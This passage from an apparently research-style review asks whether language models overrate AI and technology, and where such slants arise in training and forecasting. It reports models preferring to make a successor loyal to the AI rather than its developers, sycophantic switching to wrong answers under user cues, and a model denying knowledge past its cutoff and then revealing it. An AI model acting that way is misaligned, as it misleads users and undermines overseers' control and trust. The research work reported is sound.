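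The programme data faintly suggest that the models also overestimate some of the other newer subjects. The gap between AI and computer science alone was 39%, and it fell to 28% when the comparison included all the neighbouring subjects. A quarter of the totals in that wider comparison come from cybersecurity, which is also fashionable. But the 39% figure rests on only 84 totals, and its confidence interval runs from 5% to 83%, so the difference may well be chance.

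Models share preferences that are unrelated to AI. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name a brand and to recommend one, in 42 product categories. The two answers differed in 26 categories. For running shoes, the models most often named Nike but most often recommended Brooks. The brands they named were market leaders, while the ones they recommended were mostly niche or specialist.

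If AI recommendations worked like brand recommendations, the amount of text about AI would not be enough to explain why models rank it first. Parikh found that preference tuning changed some brand choices, so post-training may also matter. The comparison is limited because choosing a shoe is very different from choosing a career.

Older models could help show whether models favour AI in particular or any technology that was fashionable in their training text. If they favour whatever was fashionable, models with training cutoffs in 2021 should rate blockchain above comparable alternatives, and later models should no longer do so. Many older open models are still available, so this would be easy to test.

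### Technology in investment advice

Researchers have studied sector preferences mainly in investment advice, and usually for technology companies as a whole rather than AI companies. In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) asked ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5), Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000, varying the investor's age and willingness to take risks across 270 requests. Compared with a global stock index fund, the recommended portfolios held over 5% more in technology and 8% more in consumer cyclicals, a sector that includes car makers and online retailers.

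The models also put up to 28% of the money into three of the most heavily traded investments of the previous few months, compared with 9% in the fund. This looks more like a preference for whatever is popular than for technology alone.

The technology share may partly reflect a preference for American companies, which made up over 93% of the stock investments, compared with 59% in the fund. Technology is a larger part of the American market than of most others. Comparing the investments with an American index fund would show how much of the technology preference remains after accounting for the preference for American companies.

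Winder and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are also old now. Both models concentrated even more heavily on these sectors.

Over the 18 months from July 2023, the portfolios recommended by ChatGPT and Gemini performed about as well as the world fund after adjustment for volatility, while Copilot's did worse. Winder and colleagues credit the good results largely to the boom in technology shares. The extra technology was therefore not a mistake by the outcome standard in this period, but it was harder to justify by the evidence standard because the investors took on a concentrated risk they had not asked for.

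Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, tried to isolate what models already believed about companies. They gave six models equally strong arguments for buying and selling the shares of each of 427 large American companies, and asked for a decision ten times. With the arguments balanced, they reasoned, the decision should reveal the model's existing preference. They scored it as follows:

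preference score = |number of buys − number of sells| ÷ 10

Technology scored highest in only one of the six models, DeepSeek-V3. Energy scored highest in three, utilities in one and basic materials in one. In two of the six models, chance could explain the gap between the highest and lowest sectors.

The score can't show whether models generally prefer technology, although these results seem to contradict such a preference, because it ignores whether buys or sells were in the majority. Nine buys and one sell give the same score, 0.8, as one buy and nine sells. DeepSeek's score of 0.84 for technology shows that its decisions were consistent, but not whether it mostly bought or sold. Lee and colleagues could answer the question from their existing data by publishing the buys and sells separately.

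Preferences for other kinds of investment also vary by model. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025), Qwen-Plus put 65% of the money into mutual funds, GPT-4o favoured savings, and GPT-3.5 Turbo put its largest share into stocks. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) cites work by Cao and colleagues in which models trained in the United States made more optimistic forecasts for Chinese firms, apparently because of uneven training data. Models can evidently be too optimistic about subjects with no special connection to technology.

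The evidence on more recent models concerns how they choose portfolios for different clients, rather than whether they favor AI. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) had GPT-4o and three GPT-5.4 models build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients from a fixed menu of 20 products. In most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance affected the portfolio far more than age, income or investment horizon did. Web search made the GPT-5.4 portfolios more diversified but also more similar across clients, possibly because it led the models to the same current products.

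Ross and Lo did not test for a preference for technology or AI. Such a test would need to have models choose between AI funds and non-AI funds matched for risk, cost and past returns. No one appears to have run this test on current models.

### Attitudes to AGI and to algorithms

Models can also answer the opinion surveys that researchers give to people. *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis in Socially Important Issues* (Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa, 2025) used a 39-question survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could learn and apply knowledge across many fields as people do. The questions, answered on a scale from 1 to 5, covered excitement, trust, safety, jobs and possible misuse.

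The seven models averaged between 3.32 and 4.12, while three samples of people averaged 2.97, almost exactly neutral. GPT-4 was the most positive model and Google's Bard the closest to neutral. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values*, a later account of the project, adds that commercial models seemed more favourable than open ones. It also stresses that the result does not show any company intended this.

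The survey measures tone, which has no correct value, so it can't show whether the models are too positive about AGI or the people are too gloomy. All the questions concern AGI, so a generally cheerful model might score just as high on questions about gene editing or nuclear power. The models' answers also date back to January 2024.

Opinions about a technology may not predict decisions to rely on it. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested this in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* by adapting two experiments originally done with people. In the first, eight models rated how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, from driving a truck to recommending music. On a scale from 1 to 100, every model rated the experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. Calling the algorithm an "LLM agent" widened the gap.

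In the second experiment, the models received ten past predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, along with the outcomes, and had to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The expert was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a sound strategy would have chosen each equally often. Although the models' answers expressed more trust in people, they bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance or whether offenders would reoffend.

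Those results date from mid-2024. Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the pattern changed. The average trust gap was close to zero, but the models now rated the algorithm above the expert more often than the reverse. They also usually bet on the better predictor. Their bets still leaned towards algorithms, though the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

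Bo and colleagues suggest that better reasoning and more favourable public writing about AI may both have contributed, but they could not identify the cause. These ratings are only indirect evidence about AI because "algorithm" is a broader term. They do show that a model's stated attitude can reverse within about 18 months, so the 2024 survey on AGI is a poor guide to current assistants.

The improvement in the bets also suggests a possible remedy for the salary bias. The newer models mostly followed the evidence when given a track record, whereas the models in the salary test had to estimate salaries without any pay data. An assistant that looked up recent salaries for both kinds of job might add a much smaller premium for AI, or none, but Trabelsi and colleagues did not test this.

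## Does the slant come from the training text or from later tuning?

Every model in the salary and degree tests had gone through both pretraining and post-training, so those tests can't show which stage produced the pro-AI bias. Trabelsi and colleagues offer three guesses, none of which they tested. Public writing links AI with growth and innovation, so a model may learn in pretraining that AI signals promise. Post-training may strengthen the link by teaching the model that it is an AI assistant and by rewarding answers that sound ambitious or agreeable. Text written by models also ends up in later training data, which may make the association persist.

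### What next-word training rewards

In pretraining, a model reads a passage and gives every possible next word a probability. Suppose that word y follows passage x in a share p(y|x) of cases in the training text, and that the model gives it probability q(y|x). The average penalty for that passage is

loss = −Σ p(y|x) × log q(y|x)

where the sum covers all possible next words. The loss is lowest when q(y|x) = p(y|x), which means that the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text. The formula contains nothing about what happened in the world. A model therefore learns how often people write something, which can be very different from how often it happens.

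Suppose companies promise 100 products, of which 30 succeed and 70 fail. Journalists write 20 follow-up articles about each success and 2 about each failure, for totals of 600 and 140. About 81% of the follow-up articles then describe a success, although only 30% of the products succeeded. If a model has to predict whether the next follow-up article describes a success, its average loss is 0.49 when it assigns success a probability of 81% and 1.04 when it assigns 30%. Training lowers the loss, so it moves the model's prediction away from the true success rate, even if every article is accurate.

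A language model predicts each word from everything it has read so far in a passage, which can include a headline or the name of a journal. Press releases nearly always describe success, while auditors' reports often describe failure. Learning the difference lowers the model's loss, so it can learn which sources exaggerate. If the passage begins "An independent review of all 100 products found that the share still on sale was", a good model should predict a figure near 30%, regardless of what the follow-up articles report.

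This is a good argument about what a model can know. But a user who asks whether a product will succeed usually doesn't name a source, and the model could answer like the press release, the auditor or something in between. Pretraining alone doesn't determine which an assistant will sound like, and post-training may have a large influence.

Some evidence suggests that models track proportions in their training text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) counted how often years appear with different verb tenses in the training text of OLMo 2, an earlier member of the Olmo family. The models' predictions about year and tense were closer to those counts than to random baselines. Verb tense is much simpler than a technology's prospects, though, so this result may not extend to hype.

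A model may not correct for a source's bias even when it knows the source is biased. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and a Qwen model that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, two invented currencies of equal value. Anyone would choose 12 over 11, so the preference is no evidence that people like Tenits more, but the models favoured Tenits anyway. In another experiment, the models read a paper on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The more loss aversion the paper reported, the more the models showed in their own choices between gambles, even though the paper called loss aversion a bias.

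The second experiment is weaker than it sounds because the models were prompted to answer using only the information in the paper, which comes close to asking them to copy the participants. Both experiments also concern text in the prompt, which may affect a model differently from text in its pretraining data.

### How much of the training text is promotional?

The size of any inherited slant depends on how much promotional text the training text contains. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on a rhetorical habit of language models, says that copywriting, motivational posts and landing pages make up a substantial fraction of web text, but it gives no figure. It calls their influence on models plausible but unmeasured.

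In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a list of blocked terms to search 500 billion tokens from DCLM, an open collection of web text. The list flagged 9.3% of the data as general discussion of AI or as negative writing about intelligent machines and other non-human minds, including science-fiction characters such as HAL 9000. This share is surprisingly large, but it doesn't measure hype, because press releases, sceptical essays and plot summaries would all count.

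Developers also filter web text for quality before training, which could either increase or reduce the share of hype. A filter that favours fluent, informative prose would remove the clumsiest product pages but keep a professionally written press release. It might also remove an angry forum post by a customer whose product never worked. To measure the effect, researchers could sample an open collection before and after filtering, sort the samples by kind of text, and check their claims against the evidence standard.

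### Slants that appear during post-training

Researchers have compared base models with their tuned versions to study several other slants. These comparisons didn't test for hype, but they show which stages of training can create a preference.

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested seven small open model families from American, French and Chinese developers. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which had acted more justifiably. To separate real preferences from a habit of picking the first name, they swapped the countries' order and roles and asked which had acted less justifiably.

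Six of the seven base models were close to neutral, and post-training widened the differences between countries in all six. The largest change was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, where the odds given to China of being the more justified side rose from slightly below even in the base model to about 18 to 1 in the finished model.

In six of the seven model families, post-training moved the model's view of China in the direction one might guess from the developer's home country. All three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable, though only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. With only seven families, a simple count of directions can't rule out chance, although a test that also uses the size of the shifts narrowly does.

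GLM 4 was the exception among the base models. It already had strong preferences, which post-training reduced. Bladon and Bent suspect that its developer had mixed instruction-style data into the base model. They also accept that the other base models may hold preferences that a forced choice between two letters does not reveal.

If a developer's national origin can influence its models, its commercial interests might too, and every developer has a commercial interest in AI. The evidence on this is mixed. In Parikh's brand study, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their recommendations of an AI assistant, compared with 15% for other companies' models. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did.

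Susceptibility to hints also seems to depend heavily on post-training. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that C must be the answer. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without the cue switched to the wrong answer when it saw the cue.

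| Model family | Switches, base model | Switches, tuned model (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | 3,680 |

A base model that answers fewer questions correctly has fewer chances to switch, but that could hardly explain gaps this large, from about 26 times in OLMo to more than 500 times in Llama. Qwen is again the exception. Gupta and colleagues point out that its developers used earlier finished Qwen models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it. If that is the reason, a habit from post-training entered the next base model through its training text, and comparing the two stages would wrongly attribute it to pretraining. The researchers could not test this explanation.

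Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about a similar weakness. They followed 30 open models through 741 saved versions, from early pretraining to release. In each test, the model saw a moral question and a verdict the researchers had written as if it were the model's own, and then a user disagreed. They measured how much more likely the model was to abandon the verdict after the disagreement than after a neutral remark.

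Most of the models already yielded to the user before post-training began. In Olmo 3 7B, the effect of disagreement jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps, when instruction-like data entered late in pretraining. In Apertus, the effect stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, then rose from 10 to 27 points. The effect typically changed by only 11 points between the base model and the released one, sometimes rising and sometimes falling.

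The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Gupta and colleagues tested whether a model gives up its own correct answer, while Huang and Cai tested whether it gives up a verdict that someone else had written for it. A base model can seem resistant in one test and easily swayed in the other. This is a reason to be cautious about any claim that a base model has no slant, including Bladon and Bent's.

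Huang and Cai also separated how much a model yields to pressure from which questions it yields on. In six released models that shared a base with others, after allowing for how the model answered without pressure, the base predicted at most 15% of the remaining variation between questions. The version saved after preference tuning predicted 85% to 98%. If hype works the same way, a general readiness to praise technology could come from pretraining while post-training determines which technologies benefit, and an average enthusiasm score would not show this difference.

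### Slants that start in pretraining

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* found the strongest evidence for the training text as the source. It swapped instruction data between two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and tested for 32 reasoning biases. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a standard measure of how well a grouping fits (higher is better), grouping by base model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028 and at random 0.014. The pattern also held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained.

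These scores are all low, so even the better grouping leaves most of the variation unexplained. The two base models differ in design as well as training text, so a difference between them may not come from the text. Most importantly for hype, the main experiment swapped only the example answers and did not include preference tuning.

Parikh's brand study covers that stage, starting with base models. When Parikh prompted the base version of Tulu 3, an open model, with "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", it continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 tries. After "A well-known web browser is", it continued with Chrome in 10. The model had already learned from its training text that the brands people recommend differ from the ones they merely mention.

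To compare training stages, Parikh had three models choose from short lists and measured how strongly they favoured the brand that assistants typically recommend over the best-known one. The base models gave the recommended brand 54% to 63% of the probability shared between the two. Supervised fine-tuning left that share almost unchanged, at 52% to 58%. Preference tuning then raised it by 11 to 24 percentage points.

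The preference data contained almost no brands. Among 260,000 pairs of answers for Olmo 3, the better-rated answer named one of the typically recommended brands three times, and the worse-rated answer once. Preference tuning seems to have given the models a general taste that extends to brands. It also affected their choice of food. When asked to choose a sauce, Olmo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5% as a base model and 67% after preference tuning.

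Parikh suspects that the slant comes from the models that judge which answers are better. GPT-4o rated the answers used to train Tulu 3. Where GPT-4o recommended a different brand from Tulu's base model, preference tuning moved Tulu 8 points towards GPT-4o's choice. Parikh used a later release of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers, so this evidence is only suggestive.

A search of the preference data for praise of AI might therefore find nothing, even if preference tuning strengthened the bias towards AI. But it isn't clear from the brand results which way tuning would move AI. Tuning tended to favour brands that were less obvious choices for the base model, and AI is probably among the most obvious answers to a question about promising fields. By analogy, tuning could even make AI less prominent.

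Word choice also hints that preference tuning plays a role. *Artificial Epanorthosis* describes work by Juzek and Ward on why models overuse words like "delve" and "intricate". They found no evidence that the raw training text was responsible. Their results were consistent with preference tuning contributing to the overuse, but they left the question open.

### When post-training data is itself one-sided

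Post-training can amplify a slant in its own data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly gave different answers. They trained three base models on collections in which between 0% and 100% of the answers came from one group, in steps of ten. They then calculated

agreement = answers matching group 1 ÷ (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

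For example, if 70% of the training answers came from group 1 and the model agreed with that group 85% of the time, it would have amplified the imbalance by 15 percentage points. All five training recipes amplified the imbalance on reworded versions of questions from the training data. On new questions, the models still leaned towards the majority group, but less strongly.

The training recipe affected how much the models amplified the slant in the data more than the choice of model or topic did. Supervised fine-tuning alone and recipes that ended with preference tuning amplified it the most, and recipes that ended with reinforcement learning amplified it the least. When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement stayed close to the proportions in the data. Reasoning might reduce the pro-AI bias in the same way.

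A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced answers undid an existing preference, but preference tuning on balanced answers left it almost unchanged. Balanced preference data may therefore not correct a base model that already favours AI.

### Changing what the training text says about AI

The most direct way to show inheritance is to change only the training text, and none of these studies did that. Tice and colleagues did it for writing about AI, but they measured how models behave, not how highly they rate AI. They pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), each on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents in which AI systems behaved either badly or well.

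The models then had to say what an AI assistant would do in difficult situations, such as choosing whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The table shows how often the base models picked the bad option. The extra documents covered the situations in the first column of results but not those in the second.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Situations in the extra documents | New situations |
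|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the most relevant to inheritance because Tice and colleagues removed real web writing. Taking out about a tenth of the collection lowered the rate by 14 to 18 points, so the way people write about AI can evidently influence what a model says about it.

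The effect of the good stories also survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them picked the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. After post-training, however, the model trained on the bad stories behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text.

The exact numbers warrant some caution. The error bars cover different wordings of the questions, not repeated training runs, so another run might give somewhat different results. The models are also small by current standards. Finally, a model could absorb an AI character's behaviour from stories in its training text and still estimate a machine learning engineer's salary quite accurately.

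Researchers could easily adapt the design to technology hype, however, by making enthusiastic articles about some technology 1% of one model's training text and sober articles 1% of another's. They could then give both models the same post-training and run the salary and degree tests. They might not need to train from scratch, because Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the good stories only in the last tenth of base-model training. This also suggests that promotional text might matter more if it comes late in training.

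*Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?*, an anonymous paper that was under review in 2026, addresses this question directly. Trabelsi and colleagues cite it but report only its finding about the wording of questions, which would be consistent with the slant coming from either the training text or later tuning.

### Models that know nothing after a given date

Another approach is to use models whose training text stops before a given year. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), this text consists of books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model whose training text stops at 1913.

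Researchers could ask such a model about the technologies of its day, such as airships, television or radium cures. Historians know how these turned out, so the outcome standard is easy to apply, and old scientific journals would help with the evidence standard. Chatbots did not exist in 1930, so a model that overrated airships would show that inflated expectations can come from text written without any commercial interest in AI. This test does not appear to have been run.

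Telling a current model to answer as if it were 1930 would be no substitute. *Time Machine Experiments* notes that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when later events are connected to the question only by cause and effect. A model trained on accounts of the *Hindenburg* disaster may give cautious answers about airships without mentioning it.

Series of models with different training cutoffs would be more useful for recent technologies. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a Polish historical model, lists several. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, and TiMaGPT has twelve versions with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022. Their makers wanted to test forecasting with models whose training text didn't contain the answers. The same models would suit the test of whether older models overrate blockchain. The models in each series are built in basically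 the same way, so comparing them would isolate the effect of the cutoff better than comparing old and new commercial assistants.

TiMaGPT is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, a model from 2019, so it is unlikely to give useful advice. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that models trained only on historical text did best when scored by the probability they assigned to authentic answers from the period, but could not compete with commercial models at writing freely. Researchers should therefore compare the probabilities of fixed sentence endings, such as "will soon be in every home" and "will remain a curiosity". The historical text available also depends on what libraries and scanning projects preserved, and they may have kept newspapers but thrown away advertising leaflets.

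Ordinary open models allow a rough test of whether the slant comes from the training text. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a study of how models describe themselves, compares base models trained on text from different years and follows one model through 34 versions saved during pretraining. Differences between these versions can't come from post-training, which hasn't happened yet. The same methods would show whether a model's output becomes more enthusiastic about AI as it trains on more text, and whether models trained on text from after ChatGPT's release produce more hype. The collections of text from different years also differ in size and filtering, so only the saved versions of a single model give a controlled comparison.

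### When models write the next training text

If people publish what models write, a slant from either stage can end up in the training text of later models. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) looked for signs of this in the news. For each language, Juzek gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021 and compared the endings it wrote with the originals.

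In English, the model used "revolutionize" in 59 endings, while the journalists never used it. The model used "emphasize" 5,180 times, and the journalists used it 16 times. Adjectives meaning "innovative" or "groundbreaking" were among the model's overused words in 18 of the 34 languages. The model was continuing real news and still used more of these words than the journalists did, which counts against the idea that models sound promotional simply because they imitate journalists. These results do not show where the habit came from, because Juzek tested a finished assistant and not its base model.

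Juzek then tracked the 20 words that the model overused most in each language through published news. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, these words became more common in 26 languages and less common in 8, with an average rise of 15%. Comparison words, which the model and people used about equally often, became 4.5% less common. Most of the 20 words are not hype, so this doesn't show that the news became more promotional. It also doesn't show that models wrote the articles, because journalists may have picked up the words from reading. But Juzek cites studies that detected model-written text at scale in English and Italian news, and others that found AI-associated shifts in the writing of organisations, the kind of source that issues press releases.

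Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue that such loops make each new model more biased than the last. Their commentary is about social bias, and the loops it describes run through people's decisions as well as through text. For example, a user who follows a model's advice to start an AI company creates one more AI company for others to write about.

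Whether a loop strengthens hype without limit depends on two numbers. Suppose that people's own writing overstates a technology's prospects by h points, that models multiply the overstatement in their training text by a, and that models write a share m of the next collection. If these stay constant and m × a is below 1, the overstatement in the text settles at

h × (1 − m) ÷ (1 − m × a)

If people overstate by 10 points (h = 10), models multiply the overstatement they learn by 1.5 (a = 1.5), and models write 20% of the text (m = 20%), the overall overstatement rises from 10 points and levels off at about 11.4. If models write 60% of the text, it rises to 40. If they halve the overstatement (a = 0.5) and write 20% of the text, it falls to about 8.9. Both directions are possible, since some recent GPT versions tone down scientific claims when rewriting them. These figures hold only if people's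 own writing stays the same, which Juzek's results make doubtful.

A model can also pass its preferences to another model even if its text is never published. Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. Liu and colleagues found that the smaller models picked up the larger ones' opinions even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. So a developer might remove every promotional sentence from the training material and still pass on a preference for AI.

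## Are model forecasts of technology too optimistic?

Salary estimates and lists of promising fields are only indirect evidence of how a model rates a technology's prospects. Forecasts are more direct evidence, and anyone can apply the outcome standard to them once their dates have passed. Researchers have scored many thousands of model forecasts, on subjects from elections to share prices. But most researchers measured only the size of the errors, not their direction, and few scored technology forecasts separately.

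### How a model forecaster works

Most model forecasters consist of a language model inside a program that does the research. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, describe a typical design, which they built with small open models:

1. The program receives a yes-or-no question, some background, the exact rules for deciding the answer, and the date of the forecast.
2. The model writes several search queries, and the program fetches the 20 closest matches from a news archive, all from before that date.
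3. The model rates each article's relevance, keeps the best ones and summarises them.
4. The model reasons its way to a probability five separate times.
5. The program takes the median of the five.

Some developers add a recalibration step, which compares earlier forecasts with what happened. If events that the system rated at 50% happened only 30% of the time, the program around the model changes its next 50% forecast to 30%. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mentions an estimate that the surrounding program is worth about nine months of progress in the models.

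Hype could enter a model's forecast through its prior (what it would answer before reading anything) or through the articles it retrieves. The choice of questions also matters, because people tend to write questions about changes that somebody has announced or predicted, and many of those never happen. In Lu and Zhang's sample of 500 questions from prediction websites, only 15% resolved yes. A model that treats the existence of a question as a sign that the event is likely will overestimate the probabilities on a set like this.

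### Why a good score can hide a slant

The Brier score averages (p − y)² over all questions, where p is the stated probability and y is the outcome (1 or 0). Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose that 20% of a set of questions about technology milestones resolve yes. A forecaster who always says 20% scores

0.2 × (0.20 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.20 − 0)² = 0.16

and one who always says 35% scores

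0.2 × (0.35 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.35 − 0)² = 0.1825

The second forecaster's 35% is nearly double the true rate of 20%, but the 15-point bias adds only 0.0225 (0.15 squared) to the score. A forecaster who always says 5% gets the same total, 0.1825, so the score doesn't show whether a forecaster is too optimistic or too pessimistic.

The penalty is even harder to see when few of the test questions are about technology. If one question in ten were about technology, and a model's forecasts were 15 points too high on only those questions, its overall score would worsen by about 0.002. Earlier in 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap between the best models and superforecasters at 0.017. A model could therefore match superforecasters overall and still consistently overrate new technology.

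### How good the best systems are now

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that keeps adding questions about future events. In October 2025, its *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model a score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

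The superforecasters in this comparison last made predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares the models with superforecasters as they were in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable over time.

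Another objection is that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price on questions taken from prediction markets, so a system can do well on these questions by staying close to that price. Its forecasts will then be too optimistic whenever the price is. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the entrants with the market price in August 2026. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 scored worse than the price, and none reliably beat it.

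The website Metaculus gives the same new questions to professional forecasters and to automated systems, which it calls bots, so that the human baseline isn't old. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists how a team of the best bots scored against the professionals in each season. A score of zero would mean that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

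| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Chance could easily explain the last two gaps. Individual professionals still have an edge, since four of the ten beat every bot in the summer. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he wrote that the best models could not compete with the best people.

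Live contests are more trustworthy than tests on past questions because a model may have information from after its reported training cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that responded that it had no information from November 2023 onwards. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was in that month, it produced details of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that was not announced until 8 November.

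None of these results settles whether models overrate technology. The spring 2026 questions in Metaculus's contest covered technology and AI among many other subjects, but the analysis gives scores only by question type. The bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no questions, but there were too few of each to be sure of the difference.

### Do models lean towards yes?

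Early evidence suggested that model forecasts are too optimistic. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked twelve models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to forecast 31 events in a Metaculus tournament that began in October 2023. The average forecast was 57%, but only 45% of the events happened. Despite this, the median of the models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.20, almost the same as the human crowd's 0.19.

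A model with little relevant information may give probabilities near 50%, which will look too high when most events fail to happen. That can't explain an average of 57%, though, so these models did seem biased towards yes. But 31 questions is a small sample. If the events had an average chance of 57%, so few of them would have happened roughly one time in ten by luck.

Another early study, *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024), found the opposite. It asked a model for the probability that events would happen and the probability that the same events would not. The two should add up to 1, but their sum was well below that. When most questions resolve no, a model that tends to give low probabilities can look skilled, and the paper suggests that this may explain some cases where models appeared to beat people.

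Cho and Koshiyama also added the probabilities of success and failure, using newer models. The totals were 4 to 17 points above 100 for 14 of 16 models, but 5 points below for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8 points below for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the total treats success and failure alike, this result is at least as good evidence of a tendency to answer yes as of optimism about ventures.

Other recent work finds that some models lean towards yes and others towards no. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models whether particular scientific advances would happen by a given date. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 favoured yes, DeepSeek R1 was fairly balanced, and the other three favoured no. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found a similar split on logic questions.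 It cites *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), where models answering questions about legal texts in English leaned towards no.

A model's bias towards answering yes makes its technology forecasts too optimistic only when questions are worded so that yes means success. The same bias would make the model too optimistic when asked "Will the company launch its robot by June?" and too pessimistic when asked "Will the company miss its June deadline?" Most forecasting sites use the first kind of wording, so the bias would inflate technology forecasts in practice even if the model had no particular bias in favour of technology. Asking both versions of each question and checking both answers against the outcome would distinguish a bias towards yes from a bias towards technology.

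Optimism is also different from overconfidence, which pushes forecasts above 50% towards 100% and forecasts below 50% towards 0%. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered 66% of factual questions correctly and thought they had answered 70%. Models with similar accuracy overestimated their accuracy by much more. An overconfident model could overestimate both the chance that one product will succeed and the chance that another will fail.

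### What news does to a forecast

Reading news articles made one of Lu and Zhang's models much more optimistic. Without articles, its average forecast on the 500 questions was 33%, more than double the 15% that resolved yes. With articles, the average rose to 49% and the Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250. A second model's average forecast rose from 42% to 48%.

The average squared error equals the square of the average signed error plus the spread of the errors around that average, so it's possible to see how much of the damage came from the slant:

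- Without news, the slant was 18 points, which accounts for 0.032 of the score.
- With news, it was 34 points, which accounts for 0.116.

The difference between these is 0.084, about nine-tenths of the total decline. But the model became slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones. The articles contained useful information, but they also made nearly everything look more likely.

Promotional articles are probably only part of the reason. In a control test, Lu and Zhang added five invented but balanced articles on the topic to each question, and the average forecast still rose by 3 to 7 points, depending on the system. The amount of coverage may itself have raised the forecasts. Reporters write about possible mergers but seldom report that one hasn't happened.

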